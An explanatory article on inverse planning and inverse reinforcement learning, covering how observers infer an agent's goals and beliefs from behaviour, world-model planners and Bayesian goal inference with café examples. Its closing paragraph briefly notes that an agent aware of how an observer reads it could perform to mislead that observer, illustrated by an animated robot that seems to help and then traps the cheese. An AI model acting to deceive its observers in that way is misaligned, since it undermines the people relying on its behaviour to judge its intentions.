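# Inferring Preferences from Behaviour by Inverse Planning with World Models

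## What it means to infer preferences by inverting a planner

Inverse planning is a method for working out what an agent wants and believes from what it does. The agent may be a car buyer, a taxi driver, an animal, a robot or a dot moving across a screen. The observer assumes that the agent chooses its actions by planning, models that planning, and searches for the goals, preferences and beliefs that would have led such a planner to the recorded actions. Machine-learning researchers who study much the same problem call it inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), and economists call it structural estimation.

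Suppose a woman leaves her office for a coffee and walks past the café on the corner to another one five minutes further away. Most onlookers would conclude that she likes the farther café enough to make up for the extra walk. That conclusion depends on things the walk doesn't show, for instance that she knew the corner café was open. If she thought, rightly or wrongly, that it was closed, her walk is hardly any evidence about her taste in coffee. Her behaviour is evidence about her preferences and beliefs jointly, so an observer who wants to infer one has to assume or infer something about the other.

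### The parts of the problem

A *state* $s$ describes everything relevant at a given moment, such as where the woman stands, which cafés are open and whether it is raining. An *action* $a$ is something she can do in that state. Actions change the state, but often unreliably, so a *transition probability* $p(s'|s,a)$ gives the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A *reward function* $r(s,a)$ scores taking action $a$ in state $s$ by what she wants, with positive values for a good coffee and negative values for each minute of walking. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards; with $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now. Together, these five components make up a *Markov decision process* (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

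The scheme applies to many kinds of task. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, illustrate it with golf. The state consists of the hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and type of shot. The transition probabilities are more spread out for difficult shots, and every shot has a cost of 1.

A *policy* $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. To plan, the agent needs the long-run value of an action, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

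$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

Here $V(s')$ is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from $s'$ onward. A *planner* is any procedure that takes $r$ and $p$ and returns a policy. Inverse planning infers $r$, and sometimes the beliefs in $p$, from samples of the policy.

Often the agent cannot see the whole state. From the office door, the woman cannot tell whether the corner café is open, so she acts on a *belief*, a probability for each state she might be in, and revises it as she sees more. This kind of problem is modelled as a *partially observable* MDP, whose policies map beliefs to actions. In this model, an agent can act purely to gain information. For example, the woman may cross the road only to read the sign on the café door. An observer whose model leaves out beliefs would have to attribute the crossing to noise or to a preference for that side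 of the street.

### The world, the agent's model and the observer's model

So far $p$ has stood for how the world works, but there are three sets of transition probabilities to distinguish. The real world's probabilities, $p$, determine what happens when the woman acts. She plans with her own world model, $p_A$, and the observer interprets her actions with another, $p_O$. Any two of these may differ.

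Only $p_A$ enters her planning, so an observer with accurate knowledge of the world can misread her preferences if she lacks that knowledge. Suppose the corner café closed for repairs and reopened this morning, but she has not heard that it reopened. An observer who knows the town perfectly, so that $p_O = p$, sees her walk past an open café and concludes that she dislikes it. A less informed observer who also thinks the café is shut correctly draws no such conclusion.

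Much of the literature avoids the difficulty by assuming what the agent believes. Economists call the assumption that $p_A = p$ *rational expectations*. Rawat and Rust (2026) call it a strong assumption in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, their survey of the economic and machine-learning work. It is also convenient, because with enough data the observer can estimate $p$ from recorded events and then treat the agent's beliefs as known. Baker and colleagues make a similar simplification in their 2009 models, where agents see their whole environment and believe what they see. They present this as a limiting case of a more general scheme in which beliefs depend on what the agent has been able to perceive.

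*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) relaxes the assumption. Its agents know the basic structure of their task but not its parameters, and the observer uses that structure to infer what they believe. The demonstration used simulated agents on a task from neuroscience, catching fireflies in virtual reality. An observer can also infer beliefs from behaviour when the reward is already known. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis, where the server plausibly wants only to win the game. With the reward fixed, the directions of the serves are evidence of how the server thinks each direction affects the chance of winning.

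"Learned" means something different for each model. People and machines sample from the world, $p$, but do not learn it. An agent learns $p_A$ from its own experience, which in the woman's case might be a dozen walks past the corner café. An observer learns $p_O$ from data, usually a log of states, actions and next states. Every entry in that log is a draw from $p$, so a longer log brings $p_O$ closer to $p$, but not necessarily to $p_A$. To estimate $p_A$, the observer needs evidence about what the agent has seen, or has to infer the agent's beliefs from its choices. "Model-free" IRL methods, which use the logged transitions directly and never write down $p_O$, have the same problem, because they still implicitly assume rational expectations, as Rawat and Rust point out.

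### Why observers assume some noise

A planner that always takes the best action gives every other action a probability of zero, which makes it nearly useless for inference. If the woman takes three steps toward the corner café and then turns round, that one move can rule out every hypothesis under consideration. Records of many people raise the same problem, because people in the same recorded state routinely choose differently and a deterministic rule cannot account for this.

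The usual remedy is *softmax choice*, also called Boltzmann rationality:

$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. When two actions differ in value by 1, the odds in favour of the better one are even at $\beta = 0$, about 2.7 to 1 at $\beta = 1$ and about 20 to 1 at $\beta = 3$. When $\beta$ is positive, the agent chooses an action less often the further its value falls below that of the best action, so the observer can use choice frequencies to infer the strength of a preference as well as its direction.

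The interpretation of the noise is less settled. In the economists' reading, the agent makes no errors, but its reward contains an extra term that the agent knows and the observer does not. For example, the woman may have a voucher today or want some air. If these hidden terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail) with scale $\sigma$, an agent who always takes the best action will look to the observer exactly like a softmax chooser with $\beta = 1/\sigma$. The IRL literature often reaches the same formula by adding to the reward a term for the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices, so that the agent prefers to mix. Rawat and Rust show that the two derivations give identical choice probabilities, though they see no clear reason why a person should care about the entropy of her own policy.

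A third reading treats the noise as error. The formula keeps the same form, but the values in it change. An agent with hidden terms expects to benefit from future ones, so its value for a state is $V(s) = \sigma \log \sum_a \exp(Q(s,a)/\sigma)$. An agent that only makes mistakes, in the version early Bayesian IRL used, values the future as though it will always choose the best action from then on, so $V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help the woman. If she stops at the corner café one day in ten, she is either satisfying a passing want or making a mistake, and the same choice frequencies are compatible with both.

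An observer can also use noise to explain behaviour that its assumptions about the agent's goals don't account for. Baker and colleagues observe that a high $\beta$ fits direct paths very well and erratic ones very badly, while a low $\beta$ fits most paths tolerably but none closely. An observer who assumes the agent has a single fixed goal can explain a detour only by inferring that the agent is noisy.

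### Inferring preferences versus imitating behaviour

*Imitation learning* skips inferring preferences and fits a policy directly to recorded pairs of states and actions, without assuming that the actions serve any purpose. As long as nothing changes, an imitator can predict the woman's walks as well as any model of her preferences.

Suppose the city opens a passage to the right of her office that halves the walk to the farther café. She has turned left a hundred times, so an imitator trained on those walks predicts that she will turn left again. An observer has instead inferred that she wants the farther café's coffee and dislikes walking. The observer reruns the planner with the passage included and predicts a right turn. This prediction holds only if she knows about the passage, since the change must reach $p_A$ to affect her plan. Such changes can also separate explanations that previously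 fitted equally well. A large "open" sign at the corner café should alter her route if she skipped it because she thought it was shut, but not if she dislikes its coffee.

Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, say one reason to learn rewards is that a reward function carries over when the environment changes, while even a slight change, such as in how noisy the transitions are, is likely to make a learned policy unusable. People seem to expect each other's goals to carry over in the same way from infancy. In studies that Baker and colleagues review, infants of six to twelve months who had watched an agent take an efficient route to a goal expected it to pursue the same goal efficiently after the surroundings changed.

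Economists need to predict behaviour in changed environments because policies change them. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past data offer almost no guide to what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust's survey describes a 2022 study that estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then simulated the car market under other taxes. It predicted that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on fuel would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. No one has checked this prediction against real outcomes under the new taxes. A robotics experiment in the same survey did test behaviour after a change. Researchers trained a simulated four-legged "ant" from demonstrations and then disabled two of its legs. The ant failed completely when trained by an imitation method,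 but could develop a new crawling gait when the researchers used a method designed to extract a reward that would carry over to new conditions.

The advantage depends on how well the inference separates what the agent wants from how its surroundings behave. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose designers infer a reward from city driving. If that reward includes facts about city traffic, the car may do well in the city and fail in the countryside, much as an imitator would.

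### Three origins

The economic tradition took its present form with *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987), which extended models of one-off choices to sequences of choices. Harold Zurcher ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and had to decide when to replace each bus's engine. Replacing one cost roughly $8,000, but waiting too long risked a breakdown with passengers on board. Rust used ten years of monthly records on 104 buses to estimate what Zurcher expected to happen to the buses and what costs he was weighing. These included the customer goodwill he thought a breakdown would lose, which was not recorded in the company's accounts. In a footnote, Rust calls this the "inverse" of the usual problem in operations research, which is to derive the best replacement rule from known costs.

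AI researchers took up the question about a decade later, for other reasons. Russell (1998) posed the problem in a three-page abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, and Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They had two uses in mind: finding out what reward a natural system such as an animal is maximising, and letting a machine learn a task from an expert when no one can write the reward down. Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, a difficulty that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace to Russell's abstract.

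Cognitive scientists set out to explain the inference itself. Baker and colleagues proposed that ordinary people understand one another by inverting a mental model of planning, much as vision can be described as graphics in reverse. Their proposal gave mathematical form to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's earlier idea that we make sense of agents by expecting them to pursue their desires efficiently given their beliefs. An economist wants to know what Zurcher's costs really were, whereas a psychologist testing this proposal wants to know whether the model's inferences match those of human onlookers. A good psychological model should therefore reproduce the onlookers' mistakes as well.

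Economists and IRL researchers turned out to use largely the same mathematics. Rawat and Rust show that maximum causal entropy IRL, a standard method published in 2010, is nearly the same as the economists' 1987 model with Gumbel-distributed hidden terms.

### Why the kind of evidence matters

A researcher who builds an artificial agent writes its reward function and can compare it with whatever the observer infers. Rust could ask Zurcher about his choices, and thanks him for help in interpreting the results, but a conversation with a maintenance superintendent does not produce a true cost of lost goodwill to compare with the estimate. With real people, researchers have to rely on indirect checks, such as whether the model predicts choices that were not used to fit it or agrees with what other people would infer.

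Wrong rewards can fit the observed choices perfectly, so a close fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Allowing for human irrationality makes the problem worse. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer who does not know how rational an agent is cannot determine what it wants by watching its behaviour. Artificial agents avoid this problem because their designers know the planner, which is very often the one the observer's algorithm assumes. Success on such agents shows that the algorithm can invert that planner, but only data from people are evidence about whether Zurcher planned that way.

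## How an agent plans by simulating outcomes

To run a planner backwards, an observer needs an account of how it runs forwards. An agent that plans by simulation repeats this loop:

1. Propose some actions, or sequences of actions.
2. Run each one through the world model $p_A$ to find the states it would probably lead to.
3. Add up the reward along each simulated path, discounting later rewards.
4. Stop after $k$ steps, the *planning depth*, and add a rough estimate of the value of everything beyond.
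5. Take the first action of the best path.
6. Observe the result and plan again from there.

Step 6 matters because plans go out of date. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotics, gives the example of a robot sent to find a cup, wash it and put it somewhere. If the gripper closes without securing the cup, the rest of the plan no longer applies. Engineers call the cycle of planning, acting and replanning *model predictive control*.

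A single recursion covers steps 2 to 4:

$$Q_k(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p_A(s'|s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q_{k-1}(s',a')$$

$Q_k$ is the value of an action when the agent simulates $k$ steps ahead. The recursion ends at $Q_0$, an estimate that needs no simulation. A chess program might get $Q_0$ by counting pieces, and a person by remembering how well an action has turned out before.

### A two-step tree

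Suppose the woman from the office is standing outside the corner café. A coffee here is worth 4 to her, and a coffee at the farther café, a five-minute walk away, is worth 12. Each minute of walking or queueing subtracts 1 from her total value. She thinks there is a 20% chance of an eight-minute queue when she arrives at the farther café. If there is one, she can wait or buy a tea, worth 5, from the kiosk next door. Her discount factor is 0.9 per step.

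The calculation starts at the far end of the tree. With no queue, she would take the coffee, worth 12. With a queue, the coffee is worth only $12 - 8 = 4$, so she would take the tea, worth 5. The value of walking on is therefore

$$Q_2(\text{walk on}) = -5 + 0.9\,(0.8 \times 12 + 0.2 \times 5) = 4.54$$

Buying here is worth 4, so the best action is to walk on. If her choices follow the softmax rule, she walks on about 63% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and about 83% with $\beta = 3$.

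Her choice depends on her beliefs and planning depth as well as her tastes. If she put the chance of a queue at 40%, walking on would be worth 3.28 and she would buy at the corner. If she simulates only one step and has no estimate of what follows, she counts only the five-minute walk, worth −5, and again buys at the corner. If she remembers that arriving at the farther café is usually worth about 11, the same one-step plan gives $-5 + 0.9 \times 11 = 4.9$, and she walks on.

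Larger trees soon become unmanageable. With two options per step, there are 256 possible sequences over eight steps. In chess, with about 30 moves available each turn, there are 900 continuations after one move by each player and more than 700 million after three moves each. Any practical planner has to leave most of the tree unexplored.

### Planning with a learned world model

Someone can write the café model by hand, but nobody can list the states and transition probabilities behind a robot's camera images. The robot needs a learned world model, fitted to recordings of what it saw, what it did and what it saw next. People use the term "world model" loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that it covers predictive models of dynamics, video generators and learned simulators, among other things.

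Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, describes a common design with four parts:

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim E(h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat z_t \sim F(h_t), \qquad \hat x_t \sim D(h_t, z_t)$$

The encoder $E$ compresses an observation $x_t$, such as a camera frame, into a *latent state* $z_t$, a short list of numbers that keeps what matters for the task. The memory $h_t$ holds what a single frame doesn't show, such as a cup that has gone behind a kettle. The dynamics network $F$ uses this memory, which already reflects the last action, to predict the latent state without seeing the new frame. The decoder $D$ turns latent states back into observations, which helps with training and lets people inspect the predictions.

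To simulate a future, the agent encodes the current camera image once and then uses no new images. At each step, it picks an action, updates its memory and samples a predicted latent state, which becomes the starting point for the next step. Another network usually predicts the reward at each step.

The agent can't try every sequence of motor commands, so a *sampling planner* tries a selection. It might draw 1,000 random sequences of ten actions, run each through the model and add up the predicted rewards. It then keeps the best 100, draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats the process a few times. Finally, it carries out the first action of the best sequence. This procedure is called the *cross-entropy method*. Another approach uses imagined futures to train a policy in advance, so the agent can then act without much search.

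*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces the development of these systems. The Dreamer series of agents learned complex behaviour entirely from simulated futures. DeepMind's MuZero reached superhuman performance in several domains without being given the rules. More recent models train on far larger datasets. Among them, Meta's V-JEPA 2 supports robot planning, and DeepMind's Genie generates interactive environments. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, reports that on tasks including Atari games and Minecraft, agents that plan in latent space can match or beat agents that learn without a world model.

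MuZero's model predicts only the quantities needed for planning, so its internal states need not correspond to anything an observer would recognise as a state of the world. This makes inverse planning harder, because an observer may know that such an agent plans without knowing what its model represents.

### How a planner exploits errors in its model

A planner that searches for the highest score tends to pick sequences whose value its model overestimates. Suppose 1,000 candidate sequences all have a true value of 0, and the model's score for each contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The errors average roughly zero, but the highest score will be about 3.2, so the planner will overestimate the value of the sequence it picks by that amount. The expected overestimate grows as the planner searches more candidates, reaching about 3.9 with 10,000.

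Real errors are less random than this, because learned models are least reliable where they have little data. For example, if a robot's training data contains only slow movements, its model may wrongly predict that a fast swing of the arm will deliver a cup of coffee sooner without spilling any. If the reward favours speed, the planner will choose the swing because of that error. An observer with a more accurate model might then conclude that the robot's reward favours spilled coffee. Observers who learn their own models for reward inference can make similar errors.

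Small errors also build up over a long simulation. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time gets all of a 50-step simulation right about 36% of the time, if the errors are independent. Zidan and colleagues list compounding errors among the field's persistent challenges. Short simulations and frequent replanning help, because each new observation corrects the agent's estimate of where it is. But neither corrects the model, so the robot will plan another fast swing after every spill. Chu and colleagues therefore treat revising a model after repeated failures as a separate capability from simulating with it. Designers can also train several models and penalise plans for which the models predict different outcomes.

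### Where people stop looking ahead

People can't search large trees either, and psychologists have measured where they stop searching. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) taught 46 volunteers to move between six boxes on a screen using two keys. Each move won 20 or 140 pence, or lost 20 pence or a larger sum, which was 70, 100 or 140 pence depending on the group. Volunteers started from a random box and had between two and eight moves to earn as much as they could. On half the trials, they had to enter the last two to four moves all at once.

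The volunteers tended to stop evaluating a path once it reached a large loss, even when a large gain lay just behind it. Stopping cost the 140-pence group nothing, because an equally good route always avoided the loss. The other two groups lost money by stopping, yet their fitted tendency to stop was no weaker. Huys and colleagues conclude that this *pruning* is a reflex, since volunteers should have used a deliberate shortcut less when it cost them more.

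Their model of pruning changes the recursion slightly. In this task each move has a certain result, so there is no need to average over next states:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1-\kappa)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $\kappa$ is the probability of stopping, with one value after large losses and another after all other moves. If $\kappa = 0.5$ after a large loss, the agent values losing 100 and then winning 140 at $-100 + 0.5 \times 140 = -30$, although the two moves together earn 40.

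A different reward function could explain the same reluctance. Someone who looks all the way ahead but feels a loss of 100 as if it were 240 would value the two moves at −100, as if they had ignored the gain. Huys and colleagues tested this by letting the weight on each win and loss vary freely. Volunteers did weigh the large losses about 1.4 times as heavily as the large gains, but the data still favoured a model that also included pruning. Huys and colleagues could distinguish the two explanations only because the volunteers faced many different sequences; no amount of data from the single sequence of −100 and then +140 would have been enough.

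A model with full look-ahead matched 77% of the choices, and the best model matched 91%. The researchers calculated both figures on the same choices they had used to fit the models, so the figures are weaker evidence of how well the models would predict new behaviour. Besides pruning, the best model included an attraction to boxes that had usually led to good outcomes. One box cost 20 pence to enter but often led to a large gain. With only one move left, volunteers could not reach that gain, but they still entered the box about 40% of the time when they could have won 20 pence elsewhere.

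That attraction is a *cached value*, an estimate that a person builds up from past results and can use without simulating. In *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) tested whether people use cached values in place of $Q_0$ at the point where simulation stops. Thirty London students played a game in which two successive choices led to one of four final states. Each choice led to its usual next state 70% of the time and to an unusual one 30% of the time. Only one final state held a point at any time, and the point moved about every five rounds. Half the students had two seconds for each choice, and half had 0.7 seconds.

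After a round that earned a point, the possible strategies give different predictions about the next first choice:

| Strategy | After a usual, then an unusual transition | After two unusual transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulate to the end | Switch | Repeat |
| Simulate one step, then use cached values | Repeat | Switch |
| Use cached values only | Repeat | Repeat |

In both groups, a mixture of full simulation and one-step simulation explained the first choices best, and adding purely habitual choice did not improve the explanation. Students under time pressure relied more on the one-step strategy. The model-free comparison of repeat rates was slightly less clear. One-step planning was more pronounced under pressure after rewarded rounds, but the groups did not differ detectably after unrewarded ones. Because each group had 15 people, the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

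The two experiments differ on whether people use cached values at the point where they stop planning ahead. Keramati and colleagues needed cached values there because their game gave no reward until the end. Without them, a student who stopped early would have had no reason to prefer either first choice. When Huys and colleagues added cached values at the ends of pruned branches, their model did not improve. Their task gave a reward at every move, so someone who stopped early could still compare the rewards up to that point. People may use cached values only when they need them, though neither experiment tested this directly.

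### What people leave out of the model

People can also save effort by planning with a simplified model of the world, which Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021) call a *construal* in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*. In their example, someone who wants to move a coffee table thinks about how the table will slide but not about the couch behind them. The plan works in the construal, but the person backs into the couch when they carry it out.

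A construal $c$ is a subset of the causes and effects in the full task. The person plans as if only those existed, which gives a policy $\pi_c$, and then has to follow that policy in the real world. Ho and colleagues score a construal by how well its policy really performs, minus a cost for each effect it includes:

$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

VOR stands for "value of representation". Adding the couch is worthwhile if it improves the outcome by more than the effort of thinking about it.

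To test this, the researchers had 161 people steer a dot through twelve mazes, each with seven obstacles, and then asked how aware they had been of each obstacle. People were more aware of the obstacles that, according to the theory, a planner should include. To test whether people simply remember whatever was near their path, the researchers also designed mazes in which an obstacle far from the best route still determined which route was best. The theory also predicted what people remembered of these obstacles. Its predictions held after the researchers accounted for the memories of people who had only looked at the mazes, or who had followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" through them without having to plan.

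These results concern attention and memory, and they do not show how people find a good construal. Ho and colleagues solve the maze once for every subset of obstacles, or 128 times for seven obstacles, which is far more work than solving the full maze once. They say this procedure is not meant to describe the mental process.

Construals make $p_A$ differ even more from the real world. The woman in the earlier example didn't know that the corner café had reopened, but someone who walks into a couch in their own living room knows it is there and has planned without it. Knowing what a person has seen is therefore not enough for an observer to establish the model they planned with. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tries to infer such omissions from behaviour.

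### How practice changes planning depth

The tasks so far were small, which limited how deeply anyone could plan. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a game that allows deeper planning, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and the first to get four in a row wins. The paper's model of a player scores positions by counting simple patterns, searches the most promising continuations, drops branches that look poor and sometimes overlooks a pattern. Fitted to 40 people, the model predicted 41% of the moves not used in the fitting. Observers who tried to tell its play from human play were right only 55% of the time.

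Thirty people then played over five sessions. Their estimated depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and they overlooked fewer patterns. Their playing strength rose by 90 points on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. The researchers attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. Depth also increased with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile version.

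Another 30 people played with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. As in the London experiment, they planned less deeply when they had less time. With 20 seconds they planned more deeply but did not play better, apparently because they also overlooked more patterns.

The absolute planning depths are much less certain than the changes in depth. The model estimates that players plan four to six moves ahead, which is more than the players themselves reported and more than earlier studies found. This may be partly because the model often keeps searching after further search has stopped affecting its decision. A version that stops sooner gives lower estimates, and players' choices alone are not enough to determine how soon it should stop. Estimated depth increases with practice under a range of stopping rules.

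Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, argue instead that practice should make an agent search less deeply, because its cached values become more accurate and it gains less from simulating. Both accounts could be right about different tasks. In a small task the same states keep returning, so their cached values become reliable. In four-in-a-row most positions are new, so experience may do more to speed up the evaluation of each position than to improve cached values, which makes deeper search faster. An observer therefore can't assume that an expert plans further ahead than a novice without considering the task.

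### Whether a capable agent must have a world model

Some capable agents have no separate world model, only a single network that takes in observations and a goal and outputs actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if such an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, its policy must still encode how its environment works.

The proof recovers that information from a series of choices. Suppose a robot's gripper secures a cup with probability $p$ each time it makes a certain movement from a certain position. A questioner asks the robot to secure the cup either at most $k$ times or more than $k$ times in its next 100 attempts. The robot has to commit to one of these goals with its first action, say by turning left or right. A competent robot picks the likelier outcome. The questioner repeats this with different values of $k$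 to find where the robot switches, which is at around $k = 30$ if $p$ is 0.3. The questioner can therefore estimate $p$ from the robot's choices, even if nothing in its network looks like a world model.

For an agent that handles goals with up to $n$ successive parts, and whose chance of success is always at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, the error in the recovered probability is at most

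$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0.1$, this is about 0.07 for $n = 101$ and 0.02 for $n = 1{,}001$. An agent that can carry out longer goals must encode a more accurate model.

The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed probabilities, in which the agent can see the whole state and get from any state to any other. The last condition excludes irreversible events such as breaking the cup. The agent must also choose deterministically, which rules out softmax choosers. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise or see only part of the state. For agents that randomise, the recovered model is less accurate and $\delta$ must be below one half.

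Even a very competent agent can encode rare transitions with large relative errors, because these errors have little effect on its success. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is only good at goals for the very next step need not encode a model at all, in the sense that knowing its policy does not usefully narrow down the transition probabilities.

Here, "contain" means only that the information can be recovered from the policy. The theorem does not show that the agent simulates anything, and an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation would also satisfy it. Extracting the model also requires setting the agent's goals, which is easy with a robot that takes instructions, but nobody can assign the woman 100 different goals and have her adopt each one. Richens and colleagues describe their result as the missing counterpart to planning, which derives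 a policy from a model and a goal, and IRL, which derives a goal from a policy and a model. Their algorithm derives a model from a policy and a goal.

### What makes a planner human-like

The experiments suggest how to adapt the forward recursion for an observer who wants to model a person:

$$Q_k(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p_c(s'|s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q_{k-1}(s',a'), \qquad Q_0 = Q_{\text{cached}}$$

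The agent plans with the construal $p_c$ instead of the full world model, simulates only to a small depth $k$, and uses cached values for whatever lies beyond that depth. The depth should vary with the time available and with what the simulation encounters, such as a large loss. How a person chooses the construal or the depth is largely unknown, so most models fit them.

These limits produce different mistakes. Suppose the woman hears about the new passage that halves her walk to the farther café but still turns left the next morning. She may be relying on a cached value that favours the old route, and a few trips through the passage should then change her habit. Or she may have left the passage out of her construal, in which case a reminder at the door should be enough. An observer who assumes full planning could mistake the effect of either limit for noise or a preference.

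The laboratory studies could detect such limits because the researchers set the rewards. An observer of everyday behaviour has to use the same choices to estimate both the rewards and how the person plans. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) attempt to estimate rewards and planning depth together.

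## How the inference runs, step by step

After choosing a planner, including any limits on its planning, an observer can calculate how probable the recorded actions would be under each hypothesis about the agent. Bayes' rule turns these probabilities into a posterior, the probability of each hypothesis given the actions.

### Bayes' rule for goals and beliefs

Let $g$ be a hypothesis about what the agent wants and $b$ a hypothesis about what it believes. After $T$ actions,

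$$P(g \mid s_{1:T}, a_{1:T}) \;\propto\; P(g) \sum_b P(b \mid g) \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g, b)$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the observer computes the right-hand side for every $g$, then divides each value by the total so that the results add up to 1.

The *prior* $P(g)$ is how plausible the goal was before the agent acted. With no other information, the observer can treat all goals as equally likely, but common sense often rules some out. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a method for household assistants, gives low priors to goals such as putting food in the dishwasher or laying a table with very different numbers of plates and cutlery.

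The planner supplies the *likelihood*, $\pi(a_t \mid s_t, g, b)$. The observer supposes the agent has goal $g$ and belief $b$, runs the planner, and reads off the probability of the action the agent took. Any planner that outputs probabilities works, including one with a short planning depth or one that makes plans and later abandons them.

The sum runs over the beliefs the agent may hold, weighting each by its probability. An observer who also wants to infer the agent's beliefs can skip the sum and compute a posterior for each pair $(g, b)$. The formula gets longer if the agent learns as it acts and the observer can't see the whole state. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), the observer sums over every sequence of states the world might have gone through, because each sequence would have given the agent different beliefs.

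### A walk to the farther café

Suppose café A is two steps to the left of an office and café B is four steps to the right. Each step reduces utility by 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Someone who prefers A assigns a utility of 6 to coffee at A and 4 to coffee at B. Someone who prefers B assigns 4 to coffee at A and 8 to coffee at B. A woman leaves the office and walks to B.

If she prefers A, then going there is worth $6 - 2 = 4$ to her and going to B is worth $4 - 4 = 0$. The softmax rule gives her walk a probability of $e^{0}/(e^{2}+e^{0}) \approx 0.12$. The same calculation for the other hypotheses gives:

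| Hypothesis | Value of going to A | Value of going to B | Probability of walking to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers A, thinks A is open | 4 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Prefers B, thinks A is open | 2 | 4 | 0.73 |
| Prefers A, thinks A is closed | −2 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Prefers B, thinks A is closed | −2 | 4 | 0.95 |

An observer who takes it for granted that she thinks A is open needs only the top two rows. With equal priors,

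$$P(\text{prefers B} \mid \text{walks to B}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.73}{0.5 \times 0.73 + 0.5 \times 0.12} \approx 0.86$$

Now suppose there is an even chance, whatever she prefers, that she believes A is closed. If she believes this, she expects no reward for going to A, only the penalty for two steps. Averaged over the two beliefs, the probability of the walk is about 0.84 if she prefers B and 0.43 if she prefers A. The posterior for "prefers B" is $0.84/(0.84+0.43)$, or about 0.66.

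The probability that she prefers B drops because the walk is surprising only if she prefers A and thinks it is open. Allowing for the possibility that she thinks A is closed makes the walk more than three times as likely if she prefers A, but only slightly more likely if she prefers B. The odds in favour of B therefore fall from about 6:1 to about 2:1. Her beliefs now explain part of the walk, and the probability that she thinks A is closed has risen from 0.50 to 0.66.

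The two middle rows of the table give the same probability, 0.73, because B is better than A by exactly 2 under both hypotheses. If one of these hypotheses is true, no number of walks from the same office under the same conditions will distinguish it from the other.

Suppose that after one step towards B she meets a colleague, who tells her that A is open. Both cafés are now three steps away, and the observer knows what she believes. The probability that she prefers B falls from 0.66 to 0.24 if she turns back and rises to 0.87 if she carries on. The observer has to know about the conversation, because otherwise her turning back looks like a mistake or a change of mind.

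### Listing every hypothesis

The café calculation uses *exact enumeration*. The observer lists every hypothesis, solves the planning problem for each, and updates all the probabilities after each action.

*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2023) applies this inference to a cartoon about a robot and a living piece of cheese in a kitchen. The cheese wants to reach either a pink tile or a green one. The robot may want one of those tiles or neither, and its attitude to the cheese has five levels, from strongly hindering to strongly helping. There are therefore $2 \times 3 \times 5 = 30$ hypotheses. For each one, a program calculates the value of every action in every state in advance. When a character moves, the observer multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the likelihood of that move under it, then rescales the 30 results to sum to 1.

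The observer assigns a probability to every hypothesis instead of making a single best guess, which matters when there is little evidence. In one animation, the robot is programmed to be helpful, but the cheese gets to the pink tile by itself while the robot goes to the green one. The posterior is concentrated on where each character wants to be, but split over whether the robot is helpful or indifferent. This split is correct, since an indifferent robot could have done the same.

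These inferences assume that the agent isn't performing for the observer. The system's main purpose is to choose moves by their effect on a simulated audience. In one of its animations, the robot seems to help by pushing the cheese to the pink tile, then keeps pushing and traps the cheese against a wall. An agent that knew how an observer was interpreting it could mislead the observer in the same way.

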